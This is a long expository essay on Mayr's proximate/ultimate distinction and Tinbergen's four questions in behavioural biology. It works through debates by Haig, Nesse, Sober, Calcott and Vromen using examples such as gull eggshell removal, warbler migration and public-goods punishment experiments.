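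The argument works only if the gulls descend from a common ancestor that was not also the ancestor of other birds. Tinbergen inferred this largely from their displays, the postures and calls they use to threaten rivals and court mates. The displays are very similar across the group, and he thought them better evidence of kinship than feeding habits, which have to suit each species' surroundings. The little gull was a doubtful case, because some of its displays resemble those of terns.

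A tropical tern, the black noddy, also nests on cliffs and leaves its shells where they are, which suggests that the same change happened twice. But cliff nesting can't explain every exception. *Eggshell Removal By Laughing Gulls* also lists the sandwich tern and the royal tern, and sandwich terns nest on open ground. According to the Oxford film, sandwich terns leave their shells because they don't rely on camouflage. When Tinbergen wrote, nobody had made a complete survey of which species remove their shells.

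### Four questions in a two-by-two table

Textbooks usually sort Tinbergen's four questions under Mayr's two headings. Mechanism and development count as proximate, and function and evolutionary history as ultimate. Randolph Nesse, a founder of evolutionary medicine, arranged them in a table that has become very popular. He later recalled that when he began showing it in lectures, around the turn of the millennium, his audiences stopped asking about medicine and asked for copies of the slide. The version in Nesse (2019), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, separates explanations of a sequence of changes from explanations of a single form:

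| | Sequence | Single form |
|---|---|---|
| Proximate | Development: how does the trait develop in individuals? | Mechanism: what is the structure of the trait? |
| Ultimate ("evolutionary" in Nesse's version) | Evolutionary history: what is it? | Function ("adaptive significance" in Nesse's version): how have variations in the trait influenced fitness? |

Nesse uses fever as an example. A full proximate explanation describes how the body detects the relevant cues and raises its temperature, and how that machinery develops. A full evolutionary explanation describes the selective advantage of being able to run a fever, and the history of the mechanisms responsible.

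The table's columns show that its rows fit the contrast between immediate and historical causes no better than Mayr's four causes of migration did. Development counts as proximate even though it is part of an individual bird's history. A gull, for example, may incubate black eggs for weeks before it meets a black shell. Function counts as ultimate, although it can involve present causes, such as the crows that were finding eggs at Ravenglass during the study.

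If the distinction is between individuals and populations, development is proximate, because it happens to an individual gull as it grows up. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012), in *More on how and why*, complain that Mayr's distinction led many biologists to think development irrelevant to evolution. But calling development proximate doesn't imply that it is irrelevant, since an event in one animal's life can still affect which animals reproduce.

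Current utility is harder to classify as proximate or ultimate. If a gull leaves an eggshell beside its nest and a crow finds the brood that evening, the crow's visit, like the warbler's coming winter, happens too late to explain what the gull did or why most gulls already remove their shells. A separate argument is needed to infer from this year's crows that earlier crows also found broods this way.

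### Haig's diagnosis

Haig traces the trouble to the word "ultimate", which biologists have used for two different contrasts. One is between immediate and historical causes. The other is between mechanism and adaptive function, or what a trait does and what it is good for. The two contrasts sort Tinbergen's questions differently:

| Tinbergen's question | Time of the events | Mechanism or function | Usual label |
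|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | Just before the behaviour | Mechanism | Proximate |
| Ontogeny | Earlier in the same life | Mechanism | Proximate |
| Survival value, as measured at Ravenglass | Just after the behaviour | Function | Ultimate |
| Evolution | Earlier generations | Function, where selection was responsible | Ultimate |

If Tinbergen's questions are grouped by time, causation belongs with survival value because both concern the present. Causation goes with ontogeny, the grouping used in textbooks, if the questions are divided into those about mechanism and those about function. So people who use the two-by-two table are mostly relying on the contrast between mechanism and function, even if they explain the labels in terms of time.

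Okasha (2020), in *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, finds Haig's argument persuasive, including the claim that most of Mayr's followers took his "how come?" to mean "what for?". Okasha had not previously realised that this was a misreading.

The two questions can have different answers, and the kittiwake's failure to remove its shells may be an example. Perhaps kittiwakes that stayed on the nest lost fewer chicks than those that flew off with shells, in which case selection favoured staying and the change has a function. Or perhaps leaving shells about was no longer harmful on safe ledges, and the habit of removing them decayed as mutations that weakened it accumulated by chance. In that case, "how come?" would have an answer involving cliffs, mutation and drift, but "what for?" would have none. A biologist who used "ultimate" for both questions might look for a benefit that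 never existed.

Haig concludes that biologists should stop speaking of ultimate causes. His diagnosis of the term's ambiguity is convincing whether or not they do, because the same ambiguity can recur under another name. This happened in an argument over what to call the fourth cell of Nesse's table.

### "Current utility" or "adaptive significance"?

In 2013, for the fiftieth anniversary of Tinbergen's essay, the ethologist Patrick Bateson and the biologist Kevin Laland defended his scheme as still extremely valuable, provided that biologists brought it up to date. Among other changes, they proposed replacing the term "survival value" with "current utility", because natural selection depends on reproduction as well as survival. Nesse agreed that the old term was outdated but preferred "adaptive significance", and the three argued about it in the same journal later that year.

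Nesse worried that the term "current utility" invites silly answers. When he asked students about the current utility of noses, they tended to mention that noses hold up spectacles. He thought Tinbergen had wanted to know how variations in a trait affected fitness in past environments, and so helped to give the trait its present form. Identifying the selective forces might be hard, but Nesse saw that as no reason to give up on what he considered the most interesting question.

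Bateson and Laland replied that "adaptive significance" doesn't make clear whether someone means a trait's original function or its present one, which often differ. The term also implies that every useful trait owes its usefulness to biological evolution, which they considered false. A bird, for example, can learn a useful habit. They also pointed out that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had used the same joke about spectacles in 1979 against biologists who confused a trait's current utility with the reason for its origin. Using separate terms for the two is one way to avoid this mistake.

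They also read Tinbergen more accurately. He had written that he was annoyed by zoologists who thought the study of survival value must be guesswork. Both sides quoted the remark, but it makes most sense as a defence of experiments like those at Ravenglass, which tested how empty shells affect the survival of nearby eggs in the present and could not be run on the crows of the last ice age.

However, Nesse's question, "How have variations in the trait influenced fitness?", fits the fourth cell of his table better than the one Bateson and Laland wanted there, "What is the trait useful for now?" The cell is in the row for evolutionary explanations, so its entry should help explain why the trait is there. Past effects on fitness can do this, though the Ravenglass counts are only evidence for them. Experimenters can measure current utility, but it is not yet an ultimate explanation. It belongs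 outside the cell, as one of the facts that can help to answer Nesse's question.

### Are the four questions really separate?

Taborsky thinks that the separation into four was logically mistaken from the start. Survival value is one driver of evolution, so asking about it cannot be an alternative to asking about evolution. And nobody can understand an animal's development without considering both its causes and its effect on survival. He suggests that because the four levels are so entangled, the value of viewing them individually "may be limited". He also points out that Tinbergen himself called the classification "pragmatic rather than logical".

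The gulls provide plenty of evidence of this entanglement. Their response to weight is part of the mechanism of shell removal, but it also has its own survival value because it keeps them from throwing out their chicks. Learning the colour of their eggs is part of their development and is presumably useful too. The timing of the response also has a function. Tinbergen and colleagues found that neighbouring gulls prey on chicks that are still wet, and a parent reduces that danger by waiting until its chick is dry before leaving with the shell. Oystercatchers and ringed plovers, which nest alone, remove their shells sooner.

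But these examples show that a biologist can ask all four questions about each part of a behaviour, not that the questions are the same. "The gull stops when the shell is heavy" and "gulls that stop lose fewer chicks" are different claims. The first is about what a bird does with a lead weight and the second is about how many chicks survive, so either could be true if the other were false. Taborsky's point about survival value is stronger, because past effects on fitness are part of the evolutionary history of any trait that selection shaped. The two questions in the bottom row of the table therefore overlap in a way that mechanism and function do not.

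Taborsky's table keeps "proximate" and "ultimate" but divides each into phenotype and genotype. The ultimate cells are the trait's effects on fitness (phenotype) and its evolution (genotype). The proximate cells are the mechanism that produces the trait (phenotype) and the interaction of genes and environment (genotype). Development has no cell of its own, because young animals have mechanisms and fitness effects just as adults do. This removes one overlap but keeps the fitness effects of the living animal under "ultimate", which caused the earlier problem. The table also ties evolution to the genotype, which fits the gulls better than the lapwings, whose choice of fields is apparently passed on by tradition.

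A more radical rearrangement drops the rows and arranges the questions by time scale. Boise State University's *Updating Tinbergen*, a textbook chapter, describes a proposal by Bergman and Beehner (2022) that runs from changes in the nervous system, through effects that parents and grandparents pass on, to the history of the species. Current function comes last, as a consequence of all the others. This is sensible because what a behaviour does for an animal today depends on the behaviour that development and evolution have produced. But a continuous scale no longer distinguishes a change in one gull from a change in the proportion of gulls that behave in a certain way.

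Taborsky's more practical complaint is that biologists neglected some of the four questions. Tinbergen had imagined the study of survival value and causation merging into a single inquiry into how animals survive. Instead, behavioural ecology, which grew out of his work on survival value, spent roughly its first thirty years concentrating on function and neglecting mechanism. Ethologists had earlier done the reverse. The four questions did not require this specialisation, and Tinbergen had asked for equal attention to all of them, but a researcher with a good answer to one could easily feel that the work was finished.

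## Why the two kinds of explanation do not compete

Cold air explains the date of one warbler's departure, and past winters help to explain why most warblers migrate. The argument that these two explanations do not compete has three premises:

1. A proximate explanation accounts for an individual's behaviour on an occasion.
2. An ultimate explanation accounts for how common a trait is in a population.
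3. Answers to different questions are rivals only if one contradicts something the other needs.

According to premises 1 and 2, the two explanations account for different things. By premise 3, they can therefore conflict only over a fact that both depend on. The claim that a cold northerly wind triggered this bird's departure does not imply that its late-leaving relatives survived the winter, so it does not contradict the explanation based on starvation.

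Finding a proximate explanation of a behaviour is not, by itself, a reason to reject an ultimate one, or vice versa. A particular proximate explanation of migration may still be incompatible with a particular ultimate one. Explanations of the same kind can also be rivals. For example, the claim that queleas breed only because they smell wet earth rules out the claim that they breed because they see rain.

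Premise 3 may seem to overlook that one explanation can compete with another by making it unnecessary. A complete account of the mechanism does make the evolutionary history unnecessary, but only for predicting what a particular bird will do. Suppose a physiologist knows everything about a warbler's genes, brain and hormones, and about tonight's weather. Facts about ancestral winters then add nothing to a prediction of whether the bird will leave tonight. If a geneticist could assemble an identical warbler from chemicals, it would do the same thing despite having no ancestors. But a complete description of one bird doesn't include the fact that millions of others share its makeup, or explain why birds without it are rare.

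### One history with several mechanisms, and the reverse

If the two kinds of explanation answer different questions, it should be possible to change one answer while keeping the other. A good test is reciprocal altruism, the biologist Robert Trivers's 1971 theory that helping non-relatives can spread if recipients tend to return the help later. Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, points out that Trivers thought several mechanisms could produce this pattern of behaviour. People might calculate what they will get back. They might also help out of generosity or gratitude, and stop helping cheats because cheating makes them angry.

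Selection would favour any psychological mechanism that led people to help the right partners often enough. Somebody who helps a friend out of affection, with no thought of repayment, is therefore not a counterexample to the theory of reciprocal altruism. Even good evidence that reciprocal altruism made helping common would not show what helpers feel.

Conversely, one mechanism could have any of several histories. Theorists have proposed different histories for people's willingness to punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. Some involve competition between groups and others don't, but all are meant to lead to the same disposition. Because these are only proposals, they show that we can't infer the history from the disposition alone, but not that the disposition arose in more than one way.

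The ringed plovers that Huxley described may be an actual case. Plovers on the shore and on inland heaths presumably pave their nests by the same mechanism. If Huxley was right, however, selection may be keeping the habit common on the shore, while on the heaths the habit merely persists. A study of the birds' nerves would not reveal this difference.

### Does selection ever explain why an individual has a trait?

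According to premise 2, ultimate explanations apply only to populations. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober defended a strong version of this view, that natural selection can explain why a population consists of animals with a certain trait, but never why any particular animal has it.

In *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, Witteveen (2019) illustrates the idea with a woman called Rose, who chooses only blue-eyed partners. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes. It doesn't explain why Thom, her current partner, has blue eyes rather than brown, because his eyes were blue before she met him.

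Unlike Rose's choices, natural selection affects which individuals are born. Sober addressed this difference in 1995 with a small family tree of organisms that each have one parent, which *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012) sets out in detail. Selection favours trait G over trait B, which explains why organism 2 leaves no offspring while organism 3, a G, leaves two, numbered 4 and 5. If selection had favoured B instead, organism 3 might have died without offspring, and organism 4 would never have existed. Otherwise, organism 3 would still have reproduced and passed on G. Organism 4 would not have been a B in either case, so Sober concluded that only inheritance and development explain why it is a G.

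Selection can help explain why an organism exists without explaining why it has one trait rather than another. Sober compared this to ordering dessert. His sweet tooth explains why there is a dessert in front of him, but not why it is cake rather than ice cream.

Birch finds the conclusion troubling. Someone could know exactly how a chameleon grows its sticky tongue and gripping claws, and still be amazed to see one crawl out of its egg, climb a tree and catch an insect. Development doesn't seem to explain why this hatchling suits its surroundings so well, and if selection can't explain it either, it is hard to see what could.

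#### Neander's reply

The philosopher Karen Neander argued that Sober had overlooked the cumulative effect of selection on complex traits. Suppose a useful tongue requires two mutations, each occurring in one birth in a million, and the population produces a million young per generation. If one animal in a million carries the first mutation, the chance that the second will arise in a carrier is about one in a million per generation. If selection has spread the first mutation to every animal, about one newborn per generation should have both. Selection has made the complete tongue about a million times more likely to appear, so it has done more than sort tongues that would have existed anyway.

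Sober's defenders can accept all of this as an explanation of why such tongues arose in the population. But it explains why one particular chameleon has the tongue only if, under different selection, that same chameleon could have been born without it, presumably to different parents. Many philosophers hold that an organism could not have had different parents, a view called origin essentialism. Birch credits Joel Pust with showing that Sober's argument needs this view as an extra premise. Witteveen replies that Sober's critics have no worked-out alternative, and would also have to show that a change in selection could cause the same individual to be born to other parents.

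Birch is willing to grant the point about parents but objects to Sober's test. Sober treats selection as irrelevant to why organism 4 is a G because reversing the selection would not have made it a B. Birch gives a case where a test of this kind fails. A traveller is stuck in London both because leaves are blocking the railway line and because train drivers in Paris are on strike. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would alone have got the traveller to Paris, yet the leaves and the strike both belong in the explanation.

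The same thing can happen in biology. A moth is dark because its parents passed on a gene variant for dark colouring. Suppose predators were so efficient that pale parents would have died before breeding. If the moth's parents had been pale, the moth would not have existed, so it is false that it would have been pale. Sober's test would then give the absurd result that the parents' genes are irrelevant to the moth's colour.

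Witteveen answers that such critics have misunderstood what someone asking "why this and not that?" takes for granted. This seems right about the moth. Someone who asks why it is dark and not pale assumes that it exists and has one of the two colours. On that assumption, its parents' genes do make the difference and the predators still don't, so the test can be repaired without making selection relevant.

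Part of this dispute has the same source as many disputes about proximate and ultimate causes. Cheng's *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection* argues that the two sides are explaining different things. Sober's critics want to explain the whole fact that this moth exists and is dark, while his defenders want to explain only why it is dark and not pale. Cheng considers both reasonable to explain.

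#### Traits that individuals pick up from others

Cheng nevertheless thinks Sober's claim has exceptions, even on Sober's own understanding of the question. One is the transfer of genes between living organisms. A bacterium can acquire a gene for drug resistance from a neighbour. If selection had not made the gene common among its neighbours, the same bacterium, with the same parent, might well have remained susceptible.

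The lapwings may be another exception. If young birds learn from older ones which fields to choose, what a young lapwing learns depends on which older birds have survived. If selection had been different, the same youngster would have learned from different birds and might have settled elsewhere. Witteveen discusses a similar possibility, in which a trait develops normally only if enough other members of the species have certain traits. He classifies the explanation of such a trait as developmental, with a selective component. That is a fair description, but it means that past selection can be among the causes of an individual's behaviour.

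Premise 2 should therefore be read as a claim about what ultimate explanations are for, not as a claim that selection never affects individuals. The argument for non-competition doesn't depend on Sober's stronger view. Even if Neander is right, selection would be an earlier cause of the individual's trait, and an earlier cause does not compete with the later one through which it has its effect. The deaths of earlier lapwings would help explain how the older birds choose fields, and those choices would help explain what the young bird learns.

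### Ariew's statistical version

According to Scholl and Pigliucci, the philosopher André Ariew argued in 2003 that Mayr's distinction is really between causal explanations of individuals, which he called dynamical, and statistical explanations of populations. A dynamical explanation traces the events that change an organism's state, while a statistical explanation accounts for a change in a population by differences in rates, without tracing individual organisms.

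An actuary can explain why smokers make up a falling share of the surviving people born in a certain year by comparing smokers' death rates with everyone else's, without knowing how any of them died. In the same way, a 5% advantage in number of offspring can explain why a type of organism spreads without describing any individual's life.

If Ariew is right, the two kinds of explanation don't compete because ultimate explanations describe a pattern across events, while proximate explanations give the causes of each event. If we had a complete record of a warbler population over ten thousand years, it would include every hatching, departure and death and what caused each one. Selection would be a pattern in that record, not a further event, and we could see it only by comparing the birds that left in time with those that did not.

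But Ariew's version also implies that ultimate causes are not, strictly speaking, causes, which is a stronger claim than the argument needs. Each late warbler's death is a cause, and biologists can leave open whether to call the total of these deaths a cause as well.

### Calcott's missing question

In 2013 the philosopher Brett Calcott argued that Mayr had offered a false dichotomy, because "how does it work?" and "why did it become common?" leave out an important question about evolutionary change. Someone can understand how a mechanism works in an individual and how selection changed the make-up of the population without knowing how one mechanism turned into another.

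Brown uses the horse's hoof to show what the usual proximate and ultimate explanations leave out. How the hoof develops and how it works in running are proximate questions. The usual ultimate explanation of the single toe is that ancestors with smaller side toes survived and reproduced at higher rates. But that explanation doesn't show which changes in the growth of the limb reduced the side toes, or in what order, in animals that had to be able to walk at every stage. Brown describes such step-by-step accounts as typical of evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how development itself evolves.

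Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger's 1994 model of eye evolution separates the sequence of changes from the selection that might have driven it. The model starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells and alters it by 1% at a time, accepting only changes that sharpen its vision. After 1,829 steps, the patch has become an eye with a lens, like a fish's. The number of steps does not depend on how strong selection was. To estimate how long the process would take, Nilsson and Pelger had to add assumptions about inheritance and the strength of selection, which gave a figure of under 400,000 generations. The steps are hypothetical, but they show how an eye could have evolved gradually, which neither the optics of the finished eye nor the advantage of seeing well can explain.

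Calcott is right that Mayr's two headings are incomplete, which counts against Mayr's suggestion that a proximate and an ultimate explanation together give complete understanding. But the two still don't compete with each other, and the step-by-step account doesn't compete with either of them. *Why the Proximate-Ultimate Distinction Is Misleading* (Calcott 2013), a chapter, extends his criticism to research on the evolution of cooperation.

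### Nearer and farther causes

Other critics doubt that the line is sharp. Hochman (2013), in *The phylogeny fallacy and the ontogeny fallacy*, traces one version of this complaint to Robert Lickliter and Thomas Berry, who in 1990 called the dichotomy between proximate and evolutionary causes empirically untenable. Ron Amundson argued for a similar conclusion in 2005, as Scholl and Pigliucci report. Genes pass from one generation to the next only through the bodies of living organisms, so development and selection alternate. For example, an event in the development of a warbler's grandparent happened before selection acted on the warbler's parents' generation. On Amundson's view, causes can therefore only be more or less proximate or ultimate.

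This is correct about the sequence of events leading to one bird's departure. The sequence runs back from 25 August through the cold air, several weeks of shortening days, the bird's growth from an egg, its parents' return from the south, their own growth, and so on for thousands of generations. It never passes from one kind of cause to another.

A warbler that stayed too long one winter and starved without leaving young is not an ancestor of any living warbler. It may have left slightly more food for the survivors, but otherwise it had little to do with how any living warbler came to exist. Yet its death is essential to explaining why migrants are so common, because that explanation has to compare the birds that left with those that didn't. Tracing one bird's ancestry cannot supply this comparison. Explaining how one bird came to exist is therefore different in kind from explaining why a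 trait is common, even though recent and remote causes differ only in degree.

Vromen also finds several contrasts mixed together in Mayr's terms, and would use "ultimate" and "proximate" only for the two kinds of explanation, with other words for kinds of cause and for how remote a cause is. This would prevent a good deal of confusion, because a remote event in an animal's ancestry is not automatically part of an ultimate explanation, and a mechanism can be part of one if it affected which animals reproduced.

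Scholl and Pigliucci add that an explanation can leave out a cause without denying that it had any effect. A doctor may say that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy without mentioning, or denying, that the body needs the vitamin to make collagen, the protein that holds tissues together. Likewise, a biologist can explain the spread of migration without describing how warblers' brains develop. Whether the omission matters depends on the case.

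### Paying to punish strangers

Economists and biologists have argued over the distinction most heatedly in research on human cooperation. The argument centres on an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. They used a game in which everyone does well if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping money back. Macmillan's textbook figure *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation* summarises the rules. Each of four players received 20 units of money and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters increased the pool and divided it equally among the players, whatever each had contributed.

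*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, a later study of a similar game, works out the incentives when the experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6. If all four players contribute everything, each receives 32 units. If one contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, the free-rider receives 44 units, 12 more than by contributing, and the others receive 24 each.

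Fehr and Gächter's players went through six rounds in which they could only contribute and six in which they could also punish. Punishing meant giving up one unit to take three away from another player. The groups changed between rounds, and players knew they would never meet the same person twice. The punisher would not benefit if a free-rider contributed more next time, so a player who cared only about money would never have punished anyone.

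About 84% of the players punished someone at least once. Average contributions rose from round to round when players could punish each other and fell when they could not. Fehr and Gächter concluded that people punish because free-riding makes them angry, and called such emotions the proximate mechanism.

Concern for reputation doesn't seem to explain the result. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes a related experiment with a treatment in which players learned what others had contributed only after the last round. The amount of punishment was not significantly different.

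Fehr and others took these experiments as evidence of "strong reciprocity", a disposition to reward people who keep to a norm and punish those who break it, even when doing so leaves one worse off with no prospect of gain. They argued that this disposition helps explain why people cooperate so much with strangers.

#### The charge of confusing how with why

The biologist Stuart West and his colleagues objected that strong reciprocity is a proximate mechanism which its advocates had offered as an ultimate explanation. Thomas Scott-Phillips, Thomas Dickins and West made the same objection in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* (2011), warning that researchers on human cooperation have mixed up the two kinds of explanation. Saying that people contribute because others would punish them explains how cooperation works, but it does not yet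 explain why selection produced people who punish.

Someone who explains cooperation by punishment still has to explain how punishers avoided being displaced by contributors who don't punish. With the pool multiplied by 1.6 and punishment at Fehr and Gächter's price, the contributors need to spend only four units between them to remove the free-rider's extra 12. Suppose two of them spend two units each and the third spends nothing. The free-rider falls to 32 and the punishers to 22, but the third contributor keeps 24. If units of money were offspring, people who contributed without punishing would leave more descendants than people who did both. Punishers would become rarer, and free-riding would again be advantageous.

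Laland and his colleagues defended the research on strong reciprocity, arguing that it shows proximate mechanisms can belong in an ultimate explanation because they change what selection favours. This feedback is an example of what they call reciprocal causation. The payoffs support their argument when it is applied to contributing. If the contributors spend five units on punishment, the free-rider ends up with 29, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. Selection can favour contributing if there are enough punishers but favours holding back if there are none, so an explanation of why contributing became common has to mention the punishers.

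Dickins and Barton (2013), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, reply that Laland and his colleagues rely on the distinction to make this argument. Dickins and Barton are right, because claiming that a mechanism altered selection requires some way of telling mechanism from selection. The feedback also explains only why people contribute, not why they punish, since the punisher with 22 units is still worse off than the contributor with 24.

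#### Vromen's assessment

Vromen thinks both camps have misdescribed the research. He agrees with West that strong reciprocity is a proximate cause of cooperation, and a rather shallow one, because a disposition to punish does not explain what motivates the punisher. But he denies that its advocates considered it an ultimate explanation.

West's evidence was a brain-imaging paper by Dominique de Quervain and colleagues. They asked why people punish norm violators without any material benefit, and suggested that they get satisfaction from it. Their question begins with "why", as Mayr's about the warbler did, but Vromen shows that a proximate answer was what they were looking for. He compares the bank robber Willie Sutton, who, when a reporter asked him why he robbed banks, is supposed to have said that that was where the money was. Nobody would accuse Sutton of botching an evolutionary explanation.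 De Quervain and colleagues referred their readers elsewhere for evolutionary models. (Their proximate explanation may be wrong for other reasons. The psychologist Russell Poldrack used the paper as an example of the risky practice of inferring what people feel from which parts of their brains are active.)

The evolutionary models do try to explain how punishers spread. In several of them, culturally evolved social norms and institutions reduced the differences between members of a group, which made it easier for strong reciprocity to evolve genetically. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis accepted that such a model must show how punishers could spread when they were rare, as well as survive once they were common. Critics doubt that culture created the right conditions, or that uncoordinated punishment could have evolved in ancient groups without a central authority. Their objections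 may be fatal to the models, but the critics are rightly judging them as attempts at an ultimate explanation.

Vromen's defence is convincing about the research as a whole, though West had some reason for the criticism. Vromen admits that advocates of strong reciprocity often contrast it with reciprocal altruism as if reciprocal altruism were a selfish motive, when Trivers proposed it as an evolutionary explanation compatible with several motives. These advocates also sometimes seem to suggest that, because punishment sustains cooperation, the experiments help to explain how it evolved. The payoff calculation shows why that doesn't follow.

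According to Vromen, the remaining disagreement is mostly about what an ultimate explanation should include. West's side would start with the conditions that culture had created and consider only changes in gene frequencies. Laland's side would include the cultural process that created those conditions, and would also accept cultural selection as an ultimate explanation in its own right. The lapwings' tradition suggests that an ultimate explanation should be able to concern any inherited basis for behaviour. If so, Laland's side is right about cultural selection, but how far back an explanation should start depends on its purpose.

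### What one kind of evidence can rule out in the other

Evidence for one kind of explanation sometimes counts against the other, because the two can depend on some of the same facts. Selection, for example, requires inherited differences. If every female mammal that can carry a pregnancy also shows signs of oestrus during it, because the same hormones cause both, then there were no pregnant females without the signs, and selection could not have favoured those with them. Establishing this for the species Thierry discusses, and for their ancestors, would refute the idea that the signs spread because they deceived males.

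An ultimate explanation can also rule out a mechanism. If warblers migrate because selection acted against birds that waited until food ran out, hunger cannot have been the usual trigger for the birds that migrated successfully. This inference depends on that evolutionary history being correct, so a direct study of what makes warblers leave would be stronger evidence.

In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, players punished people they knew they would never meet again. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis that people punish only when they expect to benefit later from the person they punish, but it doesn't rule out that punishing brought such benefits in our evolutionary past. In small groups where people met repeatedly, anger at cheats might have brought a net benefit to those who felt it, and a mechanism that evolved there could still operate among strangers in a laboratory.

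The rise in contributions also does not show what punishment evolved to do. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) tested a version of the game in which contributing was inefficient, and found that players used punishment to enforce wasteful norms too. If the same disposition can support both useful and wasteful norms, its success in sustaining cooperation in one game is weak evidence that it spread because it sustains cooperation.

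## The continuity assumption: inferring past selection from present effects

Punishment raised contributions in Fehr and Gächter's laboratory, and moving the empty shell further away saved eggs at Ravenglass. Researchers measured both effects in the present, but an effect can explain why a behaviour is common only if the behaviour also had that effect long ago and spread or persisted because of it.

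Thierry points out that a trait's function is one of its effects, and a cause must come before its effect. The eggs that gulls save this spring by removing shells therefore cannot have caused the habit. To explain a trait by its function, biologists assume that the effects they observe today resemble the ones that produced the trait in the past. Thierry thinks all Darwinian reasoning about function depends on this premise, called the continuity assumption.

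### The inference, step by step

Anyone who claims that a behaviour has a function must show two things about the animal's ancestors, according to Allen and Bekoff, in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*. The behaviour had the effect in question in those ancestors, and the effect tended to raise their fitness. With these two requirements included, the argument from a present effect to an ultimate explanation has five premises:

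1. The trait has a certain effect in animals alive today. Experiments can test this, as the one with eggs and shells did.
2. The effect raises their fitness. To test this, biologists have to compare the survival and reproduction of animals that differ in the trait, preferably in the wild.
3. The trait had the same effect in the animals' ancestors. Fossils, related species and reconstructions of past environments bear on this.
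4. The effect raised the ancestors' fitness. The evidence is nearly always indirect, because nobody counted the ancestors' offspring.
5. That difference in fitness made the trait common or kept it common. This requires inherited variation among the ancestors, and evidence against drift and against selection on some other trait.

The continuity assumption is the step from the present (1 and 2) to the past (3 and 4). It is easy to overlook because background knowledge usually supplies it. Allen and Bekoff point out that a frog will flick its tongue at BBs (small air-gun pellets) tossed past its eyes. We don't conclude that the tongue evolved to catch pellets, because we assume ancestral frogs never encountered them.

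They contrast the frogs with ants that Deborah Gordon and colleagues studied in the laboratory. The ants changed how often they touched antennae depending on what proportion of the ants they met came from other nests. The suggestion that these contacts help ants detect intruders is reasonable, but only because ants from other nests have probably been dangerous for a very long time, an assumption the experiment did not test.

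### Traits with an earlier use

Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) explain in *Sex and Death* that a trait can be useful today without being an adaptation, and that some adaptations are no longer useful. They cite the human appendix as an adaptation that has lost its use, which they think once housed bacteria that digested cellulose. In *Exaptation*, the palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) used the term "exaptation" for a trait that is useful now but that selection did not build for its present use. Such a trait may have evolved for another use or for none.

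Their leading example comes from Darwin. The bones of a newborn mammal's skull have not yet fused, and the gaps between them, called sutures, help the head through the birth canal and may be indispensable for birth. But young birds and reptiles have sutures too, and they only have to get out of a broken egg. Darwin inferred that sutures arose from "the laws of growth" and that mammals later took advantage of them. The argument from present usefulness therefore fails at the third premise, because sutures did not ease birth in the animals that first had them.

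The failure is only partial, though. If some early mammals had been born with fused skulls, many of them would presumably have died at birth, so easier births may well explain why mammals have kept their sutures. A co-opted use can therefore explain why a trait has stayed common even when it does not explain how the trait became common.

A single behaviour can also combine parts with different histories. The black heron of Africa hunts in shallow water with its wings spread forward like an umbrella, which shades the surface and lets it see fish. Its wings look just like those of closely related herons that don't hunt this way, so fishing does not seem to have shaped them. The posture, however, appears to have a genetic basis, and Gould and Vrba class it as an adaptation for fishing. Both the wings and the posture help the heron catch fish, so we cannot infer from that effect alone which of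 them was selected for fishing.

### Surroundings that changed too fast

Hatchling sea turtles leave the nest at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark coast leads them to the sea. When there are hotel lights behind the beach, the same response leads many inland, where they dry out or get run over. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which an animal still responds to a cue that used to lead it to a good choice, but the environment has changed so quickly that the cue now leads it to a bad one.

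Here the continuity assumption misleads in the opposite direction. With the skull sutures, we risk crediting past selection with a benefit that came later. With the turtles, a biologist who worked only on lit beaches would find that crawling towards light is harmful, and might miss the benefit that made it common. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argued on similar grounds that measuring how well a trait serves its bearers today does not test a hypothesis about what it was selected to do, because the relevant environment is the ancestral one.

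The timing of breeding in birds may be a milder trap. De Villemereuil, Charmantier and colleagues (2020), in *Fluctuating optimum and temporally variable selection on breeding date*, analysed long-term records of wild birds and mammals. In the bird populations where they could identify a best breeding date, it fell well before the average date on which the birds bred. This may be because the birds have not fully caught up with a warming climate, or because cues such as spring temperature have become less reliable.

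A third possibility, which involves no trap, is that early breeding only looks advantageous because well-fed birds tend both to breed earlier and to raise more chicks. A bird in poor condition would then gain nothing by starting sooner.

### By-products that look useful

The same problem arises with the signs of oestrus that some female mammals show while pregnant. Thierry suspects that these are an accidental effect of the hormones that regulate pregnancy. Suppose that a high level of some hormone makes a pregnancy more likely to succeed and also makes the signs more likely to appear, while the signs themselves do nothing. With invented figures for 200 females, the numbers of successful pregnancies might be as follows:

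| | Signs of oestrus | No signs |
|---|---|---|
| High hormone level | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Low hormone level | 8 of 10 (80%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| All females | 53 of 60 (88%) | 117 of 140 (84%) |

Among females with the same hormone level, the signs make no difference to how well they do. A fieldworker who did not measure the hormone would find that females with the signs did better, and might start looking for evidence that the signs deceive males.

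Field studies are very prone to this error. Kingsolver, Diamond and colleagues note in *Synthetic analyses of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (2012) that most of these studies measure between one and four traits, so selection may be acting on a trait that nobody measured. The environment can cause the same error. A rich territory can make an animal both larger and more fertile, so that size seems to increase fertility.

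Even if the signs do sometimes deter males from killing infants, this could be a lucky consequence of how the hormones work. In that case, the first two premises would be true and the fifth false.

### Events too rare to leave an adaptation

Some of the most severe selection comes from events that few generations experience. Thierry argues that a trait that helps animals survive such an event is an advantage only if the event happens again, and that lineages may lose the trait in the meantime.

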